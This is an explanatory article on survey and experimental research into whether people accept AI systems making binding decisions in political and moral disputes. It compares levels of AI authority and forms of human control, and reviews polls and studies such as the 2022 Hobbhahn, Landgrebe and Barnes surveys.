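# Public acceptance of AI decision power in political and moral disputes

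## What does it mean to give an AI decision power over a dispute?

Public acceptance of AI decision power is people's willingness to let an AI system settle a dispute and to abide by the result. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and legal scholars study it, mostly with surveys and experiments. Decision power is the authority to make a decision that binds the parties unless someone overturns it. Advice does not bind them, no matter how often people follow it. Courts, councils, arbitrators and voters hold decision power today. Researchers ask whether people would let an AI hold some of this power over political and moral disputes, and whether their answer changes when humans keep the final say, meaning that identified people always have the authority to approve, reverse or withdraw the AI's decisions.

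Suppose a town can afford one shelter for homeless people and has two buildings to choose from. One is a disused school in a residential district, close to the clinic and the bus station. The other is a warehouse on the edge of town, which is cheaper to convert but an hour's walk from both. People who live near the school want the warehouse, while the charities that work with homeless people want the school. The council cannot agree, and someone proposes bringing in an AI.

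### The steps of authority

The town could give the AI very different amounts of authority.

| Step | What the AI does about the shelter | What happens if no human responds |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Compiles costs, travel times and residents' comments | Nothing |
| Recommends | Ranks the two sites and gives reasons | Nothing |
| Drafts a compromise | Writes terms that both sides might sign, such as the school with a cap of 40 beds | Nothing |
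| Decides subject to approval | Issues a decision that takes effect once the council signs it | The decision never takes effect |
| Decides subject to appeal | Issues a decision that a panel can reverse if a resident objects | The decision binds the town |
| Decides finally | Issues a decision that nobody can reverse | The decision binds the town |

The right-hand column shows where decision power begins. While the AI informs, recommends or drafts, the town can ignore it by doing nothing. When the AI decides subject to appeal, its decision stands if nobody acts, and a neighbour who objects has to notice the decision, find the right form and persuade the panel. Approval is the borderline case. The council still formally decides, because the AI's output has no force until councillors sign it, but whether they decide in practice depends on how carefully they read it and how often they refuse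 to sign.

An AI also influences the decision at the lower steps. One that only informs still picks which facts the council sees, and councillors who see conversion costs but not travel times will lean towards the warehouse.

Engineers have graded automation in a similar way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable system ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The council could therefore put the same AI at any row of the table. Their scale assumes,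 however, that whoever controls the AI also asked for the work. In a dispute, the council or the company running the AI controls it, but the outcome binds neighbours and homeless people who did not ask for it to be used.

There is some evidence that people care exactly how much power an AI gets. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of 1,535 responses from software developers, the median respondent would let AI produce work but wanted it to take effect only after explicit approval. Ten per cent would let the AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and 16 per cent accepted full automation. For design and human-facing work, the median respondent wanted only suggestions, and developers cited worries about the AI's judgement, vision, empathy and accountability. These were the developers' own tasks, with no opposing side, so the percentages are weak evidence of what people would accept in a dispute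 over a shelter.

Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute appoint a private judge and agree to obey the ruling, already has an AI whose rulings need human approval. The American Arbitration Association (2025) describes an "AI arbitrator" that drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if needed and issues as binding. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the tool accepted only two-party construction disputes argued on documents, and it had not issued its first award as of March 2026.

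### Four meanings of human control

A mayor who promises that "humans will stay in control" of the shelter decision could mean at least four things. The council might approve each decision before it takes effect, or be able to reverse it afterwards. It might set the rules, such as how many points a site earns for being near a clinic, and leave individual cases to the AI. Or the council might only be able to switch the system off.

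A council can have one of these powers without the others. For example, switching the AI off next spring would not move a shelter that opened in the autumn. In the scale that Feng and colleagues propose, an observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but cannot change what the system is doing. The EU's AI Act treats reversal and shutdown as separate powers. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and a separate item covers halting the system with a stop button.

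Setting the rules is different again, because it happens before any case arises. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) distinguish the power to define an AI's goals from final authority over crucial choices, and they want people to hold both. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an EU expert group used "human-in-command" for high-level supervision that includes deciding when and how to use a system. The group contrasted this with a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in the process, and a human "on the loop", who only monitors it.

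Specialists do not agree on what "control" and "oversight" mean. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the fact, which includes appeals to a human. By these definitions, if a town's residents can appeal an AI's decisions but its council approves none in advance, the town has oversight of the AI but not operational control over each decision. In public debate, "human oversight" commonly has a wider meaning, covering any arrangement in which people monitor or review an AI, whether or not they have the final say in practice.

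That last qualification matters because a formal power may have little effect in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives several examples. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. This habit of accepting an output because a machine produced it is called automation bias. In other cases, reviewers lacked authority. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and about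 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award with no glaring mistakes. A council that signs every AI decision within a minute has the same legal power as one that debates each decision for a week. Experiments could test whether the public can tell these councils apart and whether it cares.

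### Political, moral and legal disputes

An ordinary legal dispute is about what existing rules require in a particular case. If the builder who converts the school bills the town for extra work, the two sides already have a contract that an arbitrator can interpret. A political dispute, such as where to put the shelter, is about what a community should do together, and the decision also binds the people who lost the argument. A moral dispute is about what is right, such as whether a shelter may turn away people who have been drinking. Two friends can disagree about that for years without anyone needing a ruling. The categories overlap. A judge who must decide whether noise from the shelter is "unreasonable" makes a value judgement while applying a rule.

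In *Recital 61* of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, EU legislators wrote that AI may support judges in legal disputes but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". They also treat AI systems as high-risk if they help dispute resolution bodies interpret facts and law and the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* are near the boundary between informing and recommending. A system that selects precedents for the facts at hand and suggests how they apply is high-risk, as is one that drafts small-claims decisions, but a search engine that finds cases by keyword is not. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were postponed and apply from 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

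In political and moral disputes, there may also be no agreed standard for calling a decision wrong. Suppose the AI picks the warehouse and a resident shows that it used an outdated flood map. This is a factual error that a surveyor can settle regardless of which site they prefer, and a right of appeal to a competent reviewer is a good remedy. Now suppose the map was correct, and the AI picked the warehouse because it gave the neighbours' quiet twice the weight of a short walk to the clinic. No survey can show that this weighting is wrong. Someone has to choose the weights, and people usually claim that right because they were elected or are affected, not because they have technical skill. In this case, a better remedy is to let the council or the voters set the rules in advance or overturn the result.

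Some philosophers would object that moral questions have correct answers, so a weight can be wrong just as a map can. Even if they are right, the parties still disagree about who knows the answer, and the town still needs a procedure that the losing side can accept. A practical difficulty is that facts and values are usually mixed together. Scores of 71 for the warehouse and 64 for the school look like measurements, but they depend on the disputed weight.

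### Acceptance, trust and perceived legitimacy

Acceptance is the willingness to let someone use a decision procedure and to abide by its result. Trust is the expectation that a decision maker is competent and will act fairly or in one's interest. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision maker has the right to decide, even when one loses. A shopkeeper next door to the school might find the AI's report useful, think the AI more competent than the council, and still deny that a machine has any right to put a shelter beside her shop. She might comply anyway because a legal challenge costs too much. She might also trust the AI but not the company that trained it, or the mayor who hired the company. A question such as "Do you trust AI?" does not distinguish between most of these attitudes.

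Political scientists further divide legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from people having a voice, throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open process, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) shows how researchers turn these ideas into survey questions. In April 2019, 572 members of an online panel read a short text about the EU's annual budget. In one version politicians decided alone, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the last the AI made suggestions that politicians then passed. Participants rated statements from 1 to 5, including "People like me could influence the decision-making process" for input legitimacy. They rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate for throughput legitimacy. The output measures covered whether the decision would reach goals such as better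 environmental protection, and whether participants accepted it, agreed with it and felt satisfied by it.

AI deciding alone scored lower than politicians deciding alone on every measure: by 0.49 on input legitimacy, 0.35 on throughput legitimacy, 0.35 on acceptance of the decision and 0.22 on reaching the goals. When politicians passed the AI's suggestions, a gap of 0.26 remained on input legitimacy, but the other differences were no longer significant. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, so these results may not hold for the wider public.

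The acceptance measure averages whether people accept a decision, agree with it and are satisfied with it, a weakness that recurs in this field. People can accept a decision they disagree with, as the loser of a fair election does. A high score can therefore reflect outcome favourability (whether a decision gives people what they wanted) rather than acceptance. Every participant also saw the same budget, and none read that their own side had lost.

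### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a decision or advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

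Both effects exist, and much depends on the task. People tend to be more comfortable with algorithms for routine or numerical work and more averse to them when a task seems to need empathy or moral judgement. They also tend to be more averse to systems that act on their own than to systems that advise. Much of the early research studied advice, which participants were free to ignore, so neither effect is direct evidence of whether people would accept a binding decision from an AI.

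### What each kind of study can show

A poll of a representative sample shows how common a view is, but it is less good at showing what the view is about. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* cites a 2019 survey in which 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The wording leaves open whether a parliament could reverse those decisions, so someone who pictured a recommendation and someone who pictured a final ruling could have given the same answer.

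In a vignette experiment, such as the EU budget study, randomly assigned groups read versions of a scenario that differ in one or more features. The major advantage over a poll is that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups' average answers to the feature that changed, if the difference is too large to be luck. However, participants have to imagine the situation, and they may not imagine what the researchers wrote. Readers of the AI-alone budget text still rated the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5. Participants also rated automation only slightly higher when the AI decided alone (4.52) than when politicians passed its suggestions (4.16).

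A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Participants might choose between two procedures for siting the shelter, each with a randomly drawn decision maker, cost, developer and right of appeal, and repeat this with new pairs. If they choose 58 per cent of the procedures that include an appeal and 42 per cent of those that do not, the average effect of an appeal is 16 percentage points. Researchers can compare this with the effect of replacing the council with an AI. An appeal may matter a lot when an AI decides and hardly at all when the council does, which the average would not show. Participants may also find both procedures unacceptable but still have to pick one.

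Polls, vignettes and conjoints all record what people say. In an incentivised experiment, the choice has real consequences, usually financial. For example, two participants might disagree over how to split a sum they earned together, choose whether a person or an AI will divide it, and keep whatever share they are given. This comes closest to measuring acceptance as behaviour, because participants who hand over the decision are bound by it. However, the sums are usually small, and it is hard to reproduce a real political conflict in a laboratory, where participants don't have to deal with each other afterwards.

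## Do people trust AIs as much as humans to settle moral disagreements?

The most direct evidence comes from three surveys that Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Beth Barnes ran in 2022, each with about 1,000 Americans. Respondents broadly approved of humans settling moral disagreements by voting, debate or long reflection. Approval fell sharply when AIs were to use the same methods, even though the researchers asked respondents to assume that the AIs were wise and well-intentioned. The researchers suggested that people will hand over power as long as humans remain ultimately in control, which is one of several explanations that fit their data.

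### The case for aligning AI to procedures

The surveys grew out of a problem in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people want them to: people disagree about what those goals should be. If a company trained a powerful AI to treat abortion as murder, or to treat it as a right, it would alarm people who disagreed. They would then have a reason to fight for control of the technology, or to rush out their own version without enough time for safety work.

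In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes propose aligning AI to a conflict-resolution mechanism, a procedure for making decisions when people disagree. They were most interested in reflection mechanisms, such as long thought or expert debate, which might improve people's moral views as well as settle the dispute. Two people who will never agree about abortion might still agree to let an elected parliament decide. If so, both could accept an AI that defers to such a procedure.

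*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's earlier argument that alignment researchers should look for principles that "are widely held to be fair" rather than for the one true moral theory. The paper describes a way to do this, in which every member of a chosen public can express views and vote on what a language model's principles should be.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes another procedure. The researchers recruited 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and combined their answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values joined by 100 links. The graph covers abortion. Where two values conflicted, the researchers looked for a third that both sides considered wiser than their own. About 4 per cent of the time they found none and left the conflict out. An AI that follows the graph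 would have to use its own discretion in those disputes, which may be the ones where people most need a procedure.

"Aligning AI to a procedure" can also mean two different things. An AI could carry out the result of a real vote, which leaves the decision power with the voters. Or it could predict how a well-informed public would vote and act on the prediction, which gives the decision power to the AI.

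### Seven ways to settle a moral disagreement

Hobbhahn and colleagues used their first survey to test whether people agree more about procedures than about morality. The respondents, workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, Mechanical Turk, disagreed about morality, as expected. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. About 15 per cent strongly agreed that stopping people from crossing a country's border is immoral, and about 28 per cent strongly disagreed.

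More than 80 per cent of respondents also thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their mind on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would not change their minds even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. This may overstate how stubborn people are, because the researchers chose which facts to ask about, and some respondents' views on abortion may rest on something other than consciousness.

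Respondents then rated seven ways of completing the sentence "A good social policy ...".

| Mechanism | A good social policy ... | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | comes from a representative body, such as an elected government | Agree |
| Debate | comes out of a debate between well-meaning experts who disagree | Agree |
| Long thought | comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time | Agree |
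| Consent | has the consent of most people | Agree |
| Happiness | maximises happiness | Agree |
| Experts | comes from a team of world-class experts | Closer to neutral |
| Friends and family | has the agreement of the respondent's friends and family | Closer to neutral |

They did this for four scenarios. The first did not specify a setting. The second was set in a "good future society" where everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, better educated than today's professors and free from material need. People there consider all perspectives and try to find the best solution. In the third, set in the same society, the mechanism reached the opposite of the respondent's own view. In the fourth, it reached the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion.

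Average agreement was higher in the good future society than in the open setting. It was lower when the result went against the respondent, and lower still when the result was about abortion. It was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of mechanism and scenario, the exception being friends and family reaching the opposite view on abortion. When respondents had to pick a favourite mechanism, they most often picked democracy. Agreement with long thought was about as high in the open setting as in the good future society, and the researchers speculate that people see it as a way to reach better values no matter who does the thinking.

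So many people may have agreed with the mechanisms partly because the vast majority expected results a bit closer to their own view. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between agreeing with a mechanism and expecting it to favour one's view. All the correlations were positive but below 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that differences in one answer account for 25 per cent of the differences in the other (0.5 squared), so the researchers concluded that this expectation could not fully explain the agreement.

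This calculation probably understates how much expecting to win matters. Single survey questions measure attitudes imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. A correlation also reflects only differences between people, so if almost everyone expects a favourable result, that expectation could raise everyone's agreement without producing much of a correlation. The scenarios with an opposite result are better evidence because they remove the expected win. Agreement was weaker in those scenarios but did not disappear.

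People who agree with an item may not accept the decisions that follow from it. For example, someone can believe that good policy comes from elected governments and still refuse to obey a particular abortion law. Also, two of the seven items, "maximises happiness" and "most people consent", are standards for judging a policy rather than procedures for making one, so somebody still has to decide which policy meets them.

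The proposal faces a further difficulty because people liked so many mechanisms. In the town with two possible shelter sites, a vote might favour the warehouse while a debate between experts favours the school. Residents who approve of both mechanisms would still have to agree on which one counts. They may also mean different things by the same word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found this for truthfulness, which people seem to want universally from AI even though they have different ideas about what makes something true. People could easily disagree in a similar way about what "democracy" and "debate" mean.

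### Replacing wise humans with "benevolent AIs"

The first survey's questions about mechanisms did not mention AI, but the researchers designed the good future society partly as a stand-in for it, to see whether people would in principle let benevolent, well-aligned systems resolve moral disagreements. The favourable answers made the researchers cautiously optimistic that the public could support AI aligned to reflection procedures, regardless of who controlled it.

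In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested how robust this result was. They first checked whether the question's wording had produced the agreement. Some respondents got the original question, some got a version with the order of agreement and disagreement switched, and some rated how good the result would be instead of how much they agreed. The answers were similar in all three groups.

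Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then tried to lower respondents' agreement. They reminded one group to answer truthfully and told two other groups that the mechanism would reach the opposite of their view on abortion. Agreement fell only in the abortion groups. In another set of questions, the decision makers had different political or moral views from the respondent, or the question reminded respondents that people have flaws. Agreement fell in all three versions. They concluded that people judge a mechanism partly by its results and partly by who runs it.

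The last change replaced the humans with AIs. Respondents imagined a future society "where all decision makers are artificial intelligences". These AIs, which the questionnaire called "benevolent AIs", had the same virtues as the future humans: they were much smarter than the smartest people today and better educated than professors, considered all perspectives, and intended to find the best solution. Respondents rated the same mechanisms as before, and agreed with them much less than the first sample had for future humans.

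Hobbhahn and Landgrebe show the drop in a graph and describe it in words but don't give the averages, so it is not entirely clear whether people opposed the AIs or were only less enthusiastic about them. *Aligned with who?*, an outside reader's summary on an online forum, lists the AI scenario as one of the exceptions to the general finding that people agreed with the mechanisms.

In either case, the result is a problem for the proposal that led to the surveys. The benevolent AIs were supposed to use procedures that respondents liked, such as debating or thinking for a long time, but respondents also cared who carried out the procedure.

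Hobbhahn and Landgrebe say they are somewhat concerned about these attitudes. They think the result strengthens the case for building AIs that derive their values as humans do, and for teaching the public how advanced AIs make decisions. They mention interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, as one way to explain why an AI made a particular decision. Such explanations may help, but the survey doesn't provide evidence of this because respondents didn't see any.

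### Is human control what people want?

In what they call a positive interpretation, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that people are fine with giving power to a mechanism "as long as humans are ultimately in control". They later add that these humans must be trustworthy. If this interpretation is right, the designers of an AI judge or AI council could win acceptance by giving humans the final say.

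The surveys cannot confirm this because the two scenarios differed in both who made the decisions and whether humans had ultimate control. Humans had both roles in the good future society, while in the AI scenario AIs made the decisions and no human had any control. Nobody rated a scenario in which AIs make decisions that humans can reverse.

The 2022 results could mean that people mainly object to losing human control, or that they mainly object to AIs as decision makers. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept a mechanism run by humans and 30 per cent accept it when AIs decide alone (these numbers are invented). If 65 per cent accepted it when humans could reverse the AIs' decisions, the loss of human control would explain most of the drop. If only 35 per cent did, the main objection would be to AIs as decision makers.

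The human scenario describes a whole society of wise, educated people whose physical needs are met, while the AI scenario describes only the decision makers. Some of the drop could come from this difference, though the researchers write that the scenarios differ only in whether humans or AIs make the decisions.

Some of the mechanisms also become confusing when AIs make all the decisions. Democracy, for example, involves a representative body of the people, and it is unclear whether humans would still vote for it or sit in it. A respondent who thought humans would lose the vote could reject the scenario for that reason alone, without any opinion on how well AIs reason about abortion. Others may not have believed that the AIs would be benevolent. Even if a questionnaire stipulates this, people who think no company would build such an AI may judge the AI they expect instead.

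Another weakness is that one sample rated the future humans and a second sample rated the AIs, and the researchers did not assign people to the two scenarios at random. However, they recruited both samples in the same way, and the second sample answered the original question much as the first had. A large difference between the samples would probably have shown up in those answers. The order of the questions could also have had an effect. If respondents got the questions in the order in which Hobbhahn and Landgrebe describe them, they had read about unwelcome results, opponents in charge and human flaws just before the question about the AIs.

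The follow-up also provides some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. Humans were in control in all the versions about opposing political and moral views, but agreement still fell. A neighbour of the proposed shelter who distrusts the council may not be reassured to hear that the council can overrule the AI. The version of the hypothesis that requires trustworthy humans fits this result better, but that requirement is harder to meet because the two sides in a moral dispute often trust different people.

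A good test would randomly assign people to AI decisions with or without a human final say. The EU budget experiment came close, but in the version with both politicians and an AI, the AI only made suggestions and had no decision power.

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in which 1,500 Americans would read about either AI judges or autonomous weapons. In one version the AI is fully autonomous, and in the other a human authorises each decision or can override it. Participants would first choose between the AI and the existing human system, assuming both perform equally well. They would then say whether they would switch if the AI were 1 per cent better, 5 per cent better and so on, up to 100 per cent for those who keep refusing. Comparing the two versions would measure how much people value human control. For example, if people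 demand a 30 per cent improvement from an autonomous judge but only 5 per cent from one that a human can overrule, they value the override as much as 25 points of performance.

The registration dates from May 2026 and contains no results. The design combines authorising a decision and being able to override it in a single condition, so the study cannot show which power matters more to people.

### Who should write the AI's instructions?

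In their third survey, published in March 2023, the same researchers asked about three AI systems that they thought could exist within a decade: a personal assistant, a government adviser that helps set policy and create laws, and a robot employee. All three were much smarter than people, "neither good nor evil" and very good at following the intent of their instructions. The government adviser might have to say whether abortion should be legal or draft a bill on housing. Participants in the first four trial runs misunderstood what kind of AI the researchers meant, and only the fifth version of the text worked.

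Participants rated five ways of choosing the AI's instructions. The AI could:

- do whatever the company that made it wants
- ask a wide range of people what they prefer
- follow the values of the people using it
- do what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- consider many possible outcomes and do what it believes is best for society

*Aligned with who?* asked participants how such an AI should be designed and how much they would trust it. The most popular option was for the AI to do what is best for society. Asking a wide range of people and predicting the users' considered view were roughly tied for second, followed by the users' values. The company's wishes came last, and did especially badly on trust.

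Following the users' values was popular for the other systems but not for the government adviser. This makes sense because a personal assistant that follows its owner's values mostly affects its owner, while a government adviser that follows the values of its users, who are officials, would affect everyone.

The most popular option also gives the AI the most room for its own judgement, which is surprising given the reaction to benevolent AIs. *Aligned with who?* notes this tension and suggests that it may come from noise or from the earlier scenario, in which all decision makers were AIs. Another likely reason is that the government adviser only gives advice, which a government could ignore. Participants were also comparing instructions for an AI that the researchers had told them to assume existed, so they could prefer one instruction to another and still not want anyone to build the AI.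 The wording may have helped too, since few people oppose "the best societal outcome", while "whatever the company wants" immediately sounds bad.

Later polls also found distrust of AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) reports that 55 per cent of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trust the companies that build them. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that 59 per cent of them had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This distrust is a problem for the human-control hypothesis in practice, because the humans in ultimate control of a powerful AI would probably work for a company or a government.

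### Bias, sampling and timing

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses, including acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. This could have inflated agreement with all seven mechanisms, since every item was a positive statement about good policy. The follow-up partly addresses this concern, because respondents who rated how good the result would be had no statement to agree with and were about as favourable. Switching the order of the answers is a weaker check, because it mainly catches people who pick the first option they see. The survey would have been better with some negative statements, such as "a good social policy does not depend on what most people want".

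Acquiescence bias makes it hard to tell how much people like democracy or debate, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between humans and AIs. People who tend to agree with any statement should do so whether it is about humans or AIs.

The sample is a more serious limit on what the surveys can show about the public. Respondents to the first survey were not nationally representative, the researchers did not know their political affiliation, and all lived in the United States. People who do small online jobs may well be more comfortable with technology than the average American. The researchers warn that the results might differ between cultures.

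The surveys also predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Few respondents could have discussed a moral problem with a capable chatbot, so the phrase "benevolent AIs" probably made many of them think of films or news stories. Opinions based on so little experience could have changed a lot since then.

### Evidence since 2022

In more recent polling, people still seem to distrust AI on moral questions, even as it has become more familiar. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens in spring 2026 and found that only 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. For providing accurate information, the figures were 47 and 45 per cent, so doubts about AI's accuracy do not fully explain the distrust. However, YouGov did not ask the same question about humans, and many Americans might not trust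 politicians or judges to make ethical decisions either.

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with 2,604 participants, in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. This may help to explain the 2022 results. Respondents in the first survey tended to support mechanisms they expected to eventually reach their own view. If people don't expect this from AIs, they have less reason to support an AI-run mechanism, even one as popular as debate.

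The Rutgers University survey *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (August 2026) is closer to the human-control hypothesis. It reports that Americans are fairly open to AI playing a part but do not want it to make the final decision. The hypothesis predicts this result, but one would also expect it if people simply preferred AI to do less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the AI's job the same and vary only whether a human can overrule it.

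*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 participants rated their preference for AI either in making moral decisions or in checking that others comply with moral rules. The average rating was 34.5 for making decisions and 46.9 for checking compliance. An AI that checks compliance leaves the moral choice to whoever wrote the rules, which could explain the difference, but participants mostly gave other reasons. In the decision-making group, 52 per cent mentioned that moral situations are unique, compared with 33 per cent in the compliance group. In the compliance group, 35 per cent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent in the decision-making group.

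## Do citizens want AI to make political decisions?

Support for letting AI make political decisions varies widely between polls. In a 2021 university survey, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing parliamentary seats with algorithms. In a more recent survey of people in 69 countries, 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. Opinions may have changed in between, but most of the gap seems to come from differences in what the surveys asked. Many people think an AI could decide better than politicians, and even more would like an AI's help with decisions, but very few want it to decide for them.

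### Early polls in Europe

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* gives more detail on the 2019 survey that the EU budget study cited. The Spanish university's Center for the Governance of Change ran the survey in eight countries and found that one in four Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The figure was one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. The university described these people as preferring AI to politicians, whereas the EU budget study described them as somewhat or totally in favour of the idea. These attitudes are different, because a person can be somewhat in favour of letting an AI choose the site of a homeless shelter and still prefer the council to do it.

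Diego Rubio, the centre's director, thought the answers probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. The university also saw a "strange paradox", because 70 per cent of respondents wanted strong measures to curb automation, even if that slowed technological progress. There may be no paradox, since the 25 per cent who favoured AI government and the 70 per cent who wanted to curb automation could have been entirely different people.

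By 2021, after a year of lockdowns, support seemed to have doubled. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing parliamentary seats with AI algorithms. The headline goes further than this finding, because someone could support giving an algorithm some seats without wanting it to have decision power on its own. If it held 10 of a parliament's 600 seats, for example, the human members could still outvote it.

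In the same survey, only a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a work visa. This is odd, because later studies find that people are more comfortable with AI in routine administration than in politics. The wording may explain some of the difference, since people can support using an algorithm without preferring it to a person. But many respondents also seem to have used the question about parliament to complain about their MPs.

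Only 31 per cent of Britons supported the idea in 2021, 20 points below the European figure. Two years earlier, Britons had been more favourable than the average European. British opinion hardly changed between the surveys, while the European figure doubled. If people had warmed to AI government during the pandemic, British support would probably have risen too. The new question and the different set of countries probably explain much of the European increase.

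In October 2025, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* reported that 90.3 per cent of 3,010 adults in ten countries would rather have a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes than a flawless AI boss. The figure ranged from 84 to 95 per cent across countries. More than 80 per cent would not let an AI manage their personal finances. These questions were not about political decisions, but a boss, like a parliament, can make decisions that bind people who disagree.

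### The same people, different questions

These polls are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. The Collective Intelligence Project avoided some of this difficulty in its ninth Global Dialogue by asking one group, 1,103 people in 69 countries, many questions about AI and democracy. In that group, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.

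At least nine in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better than representatives did not choose to let it decide, because the 3.7 per cent who did would make up only a tenth of that group even if they all belonged to it. A poll about how well AI would decide is therefore a very poor guide to how many people would give it decision power.

The table compares these answers with others from the project and from IE University.

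| What respondents supported or agreed with | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing parliamentary seats with AI algorithms | IE University, 2021, Europeans | 51% |
| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | Collective Intelligence Project, ninth dialogue | 36.6% |
| An AI quickly applying existing rules, over a longer in-person meeting | Collective Intelligence Project, ninth dialogue | 33.0% |
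| An AI should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | 28% |
| AI making important decisions about running the country | IE University, 2019 | 25% |
| Making common ground that an AI has found the basis for new policy or rules | Collective Intelligence Project, ninth dialogue | 13.5% |
| An AI deciding community matters on their behalf | Collective Intelligence Project, ninth dialogue | 3.7% |

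Answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. A third of people would take a quick answer from an AI over a long meeting, but in that question somebody else had already written the rules, and the only other option was one that many people find tedious. The question that produced 3.7 per cent let people choose to make the decision themselves, which was far more popular. The other questions, like the 2019 one, leave open whether a human could overturn the AI.

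The project also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. This is strong evidence that people have objections other than doubts about AI's competence, although some respondents may not have believed the assumption, as with the "benevolent AIs" in the 2022 surveys. The remaining third did not necessarily want AI to make the rules, since they may only have been unwilling to rule it out in every case.

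Respondents could also write explanations and vote on each other's. In one of the most popular explanations, a participant argued that humans should decide because they have to live with the decision, while the AI is "not affected at all". At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed. This objection concerns input legitimacy, so making the AI more accurate would not address it.

### Many people don't want a human to decide for them either

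Respondents mostly resisted having anyone else decide, whether human or AI. Only 12.1 per cent were happy for someone else to decide, with 3.7 per cent choosing the AI and 8.4 per cent choosing a human who decides on their behalf. This group preferred humans by more than two to one, so there was also some resistance to AI as such.

The 3.7 per cent probably understates how many people would go along with an AI's decisions if their council introduced one, because the question was about what respondents would like most, and people put up with many arrangements that are not their favourite. For example, nearly all of these respondents live under governments in which other people make decisions for them, and it is unlikely that more than 90 per cent of them want to abolish town councils.

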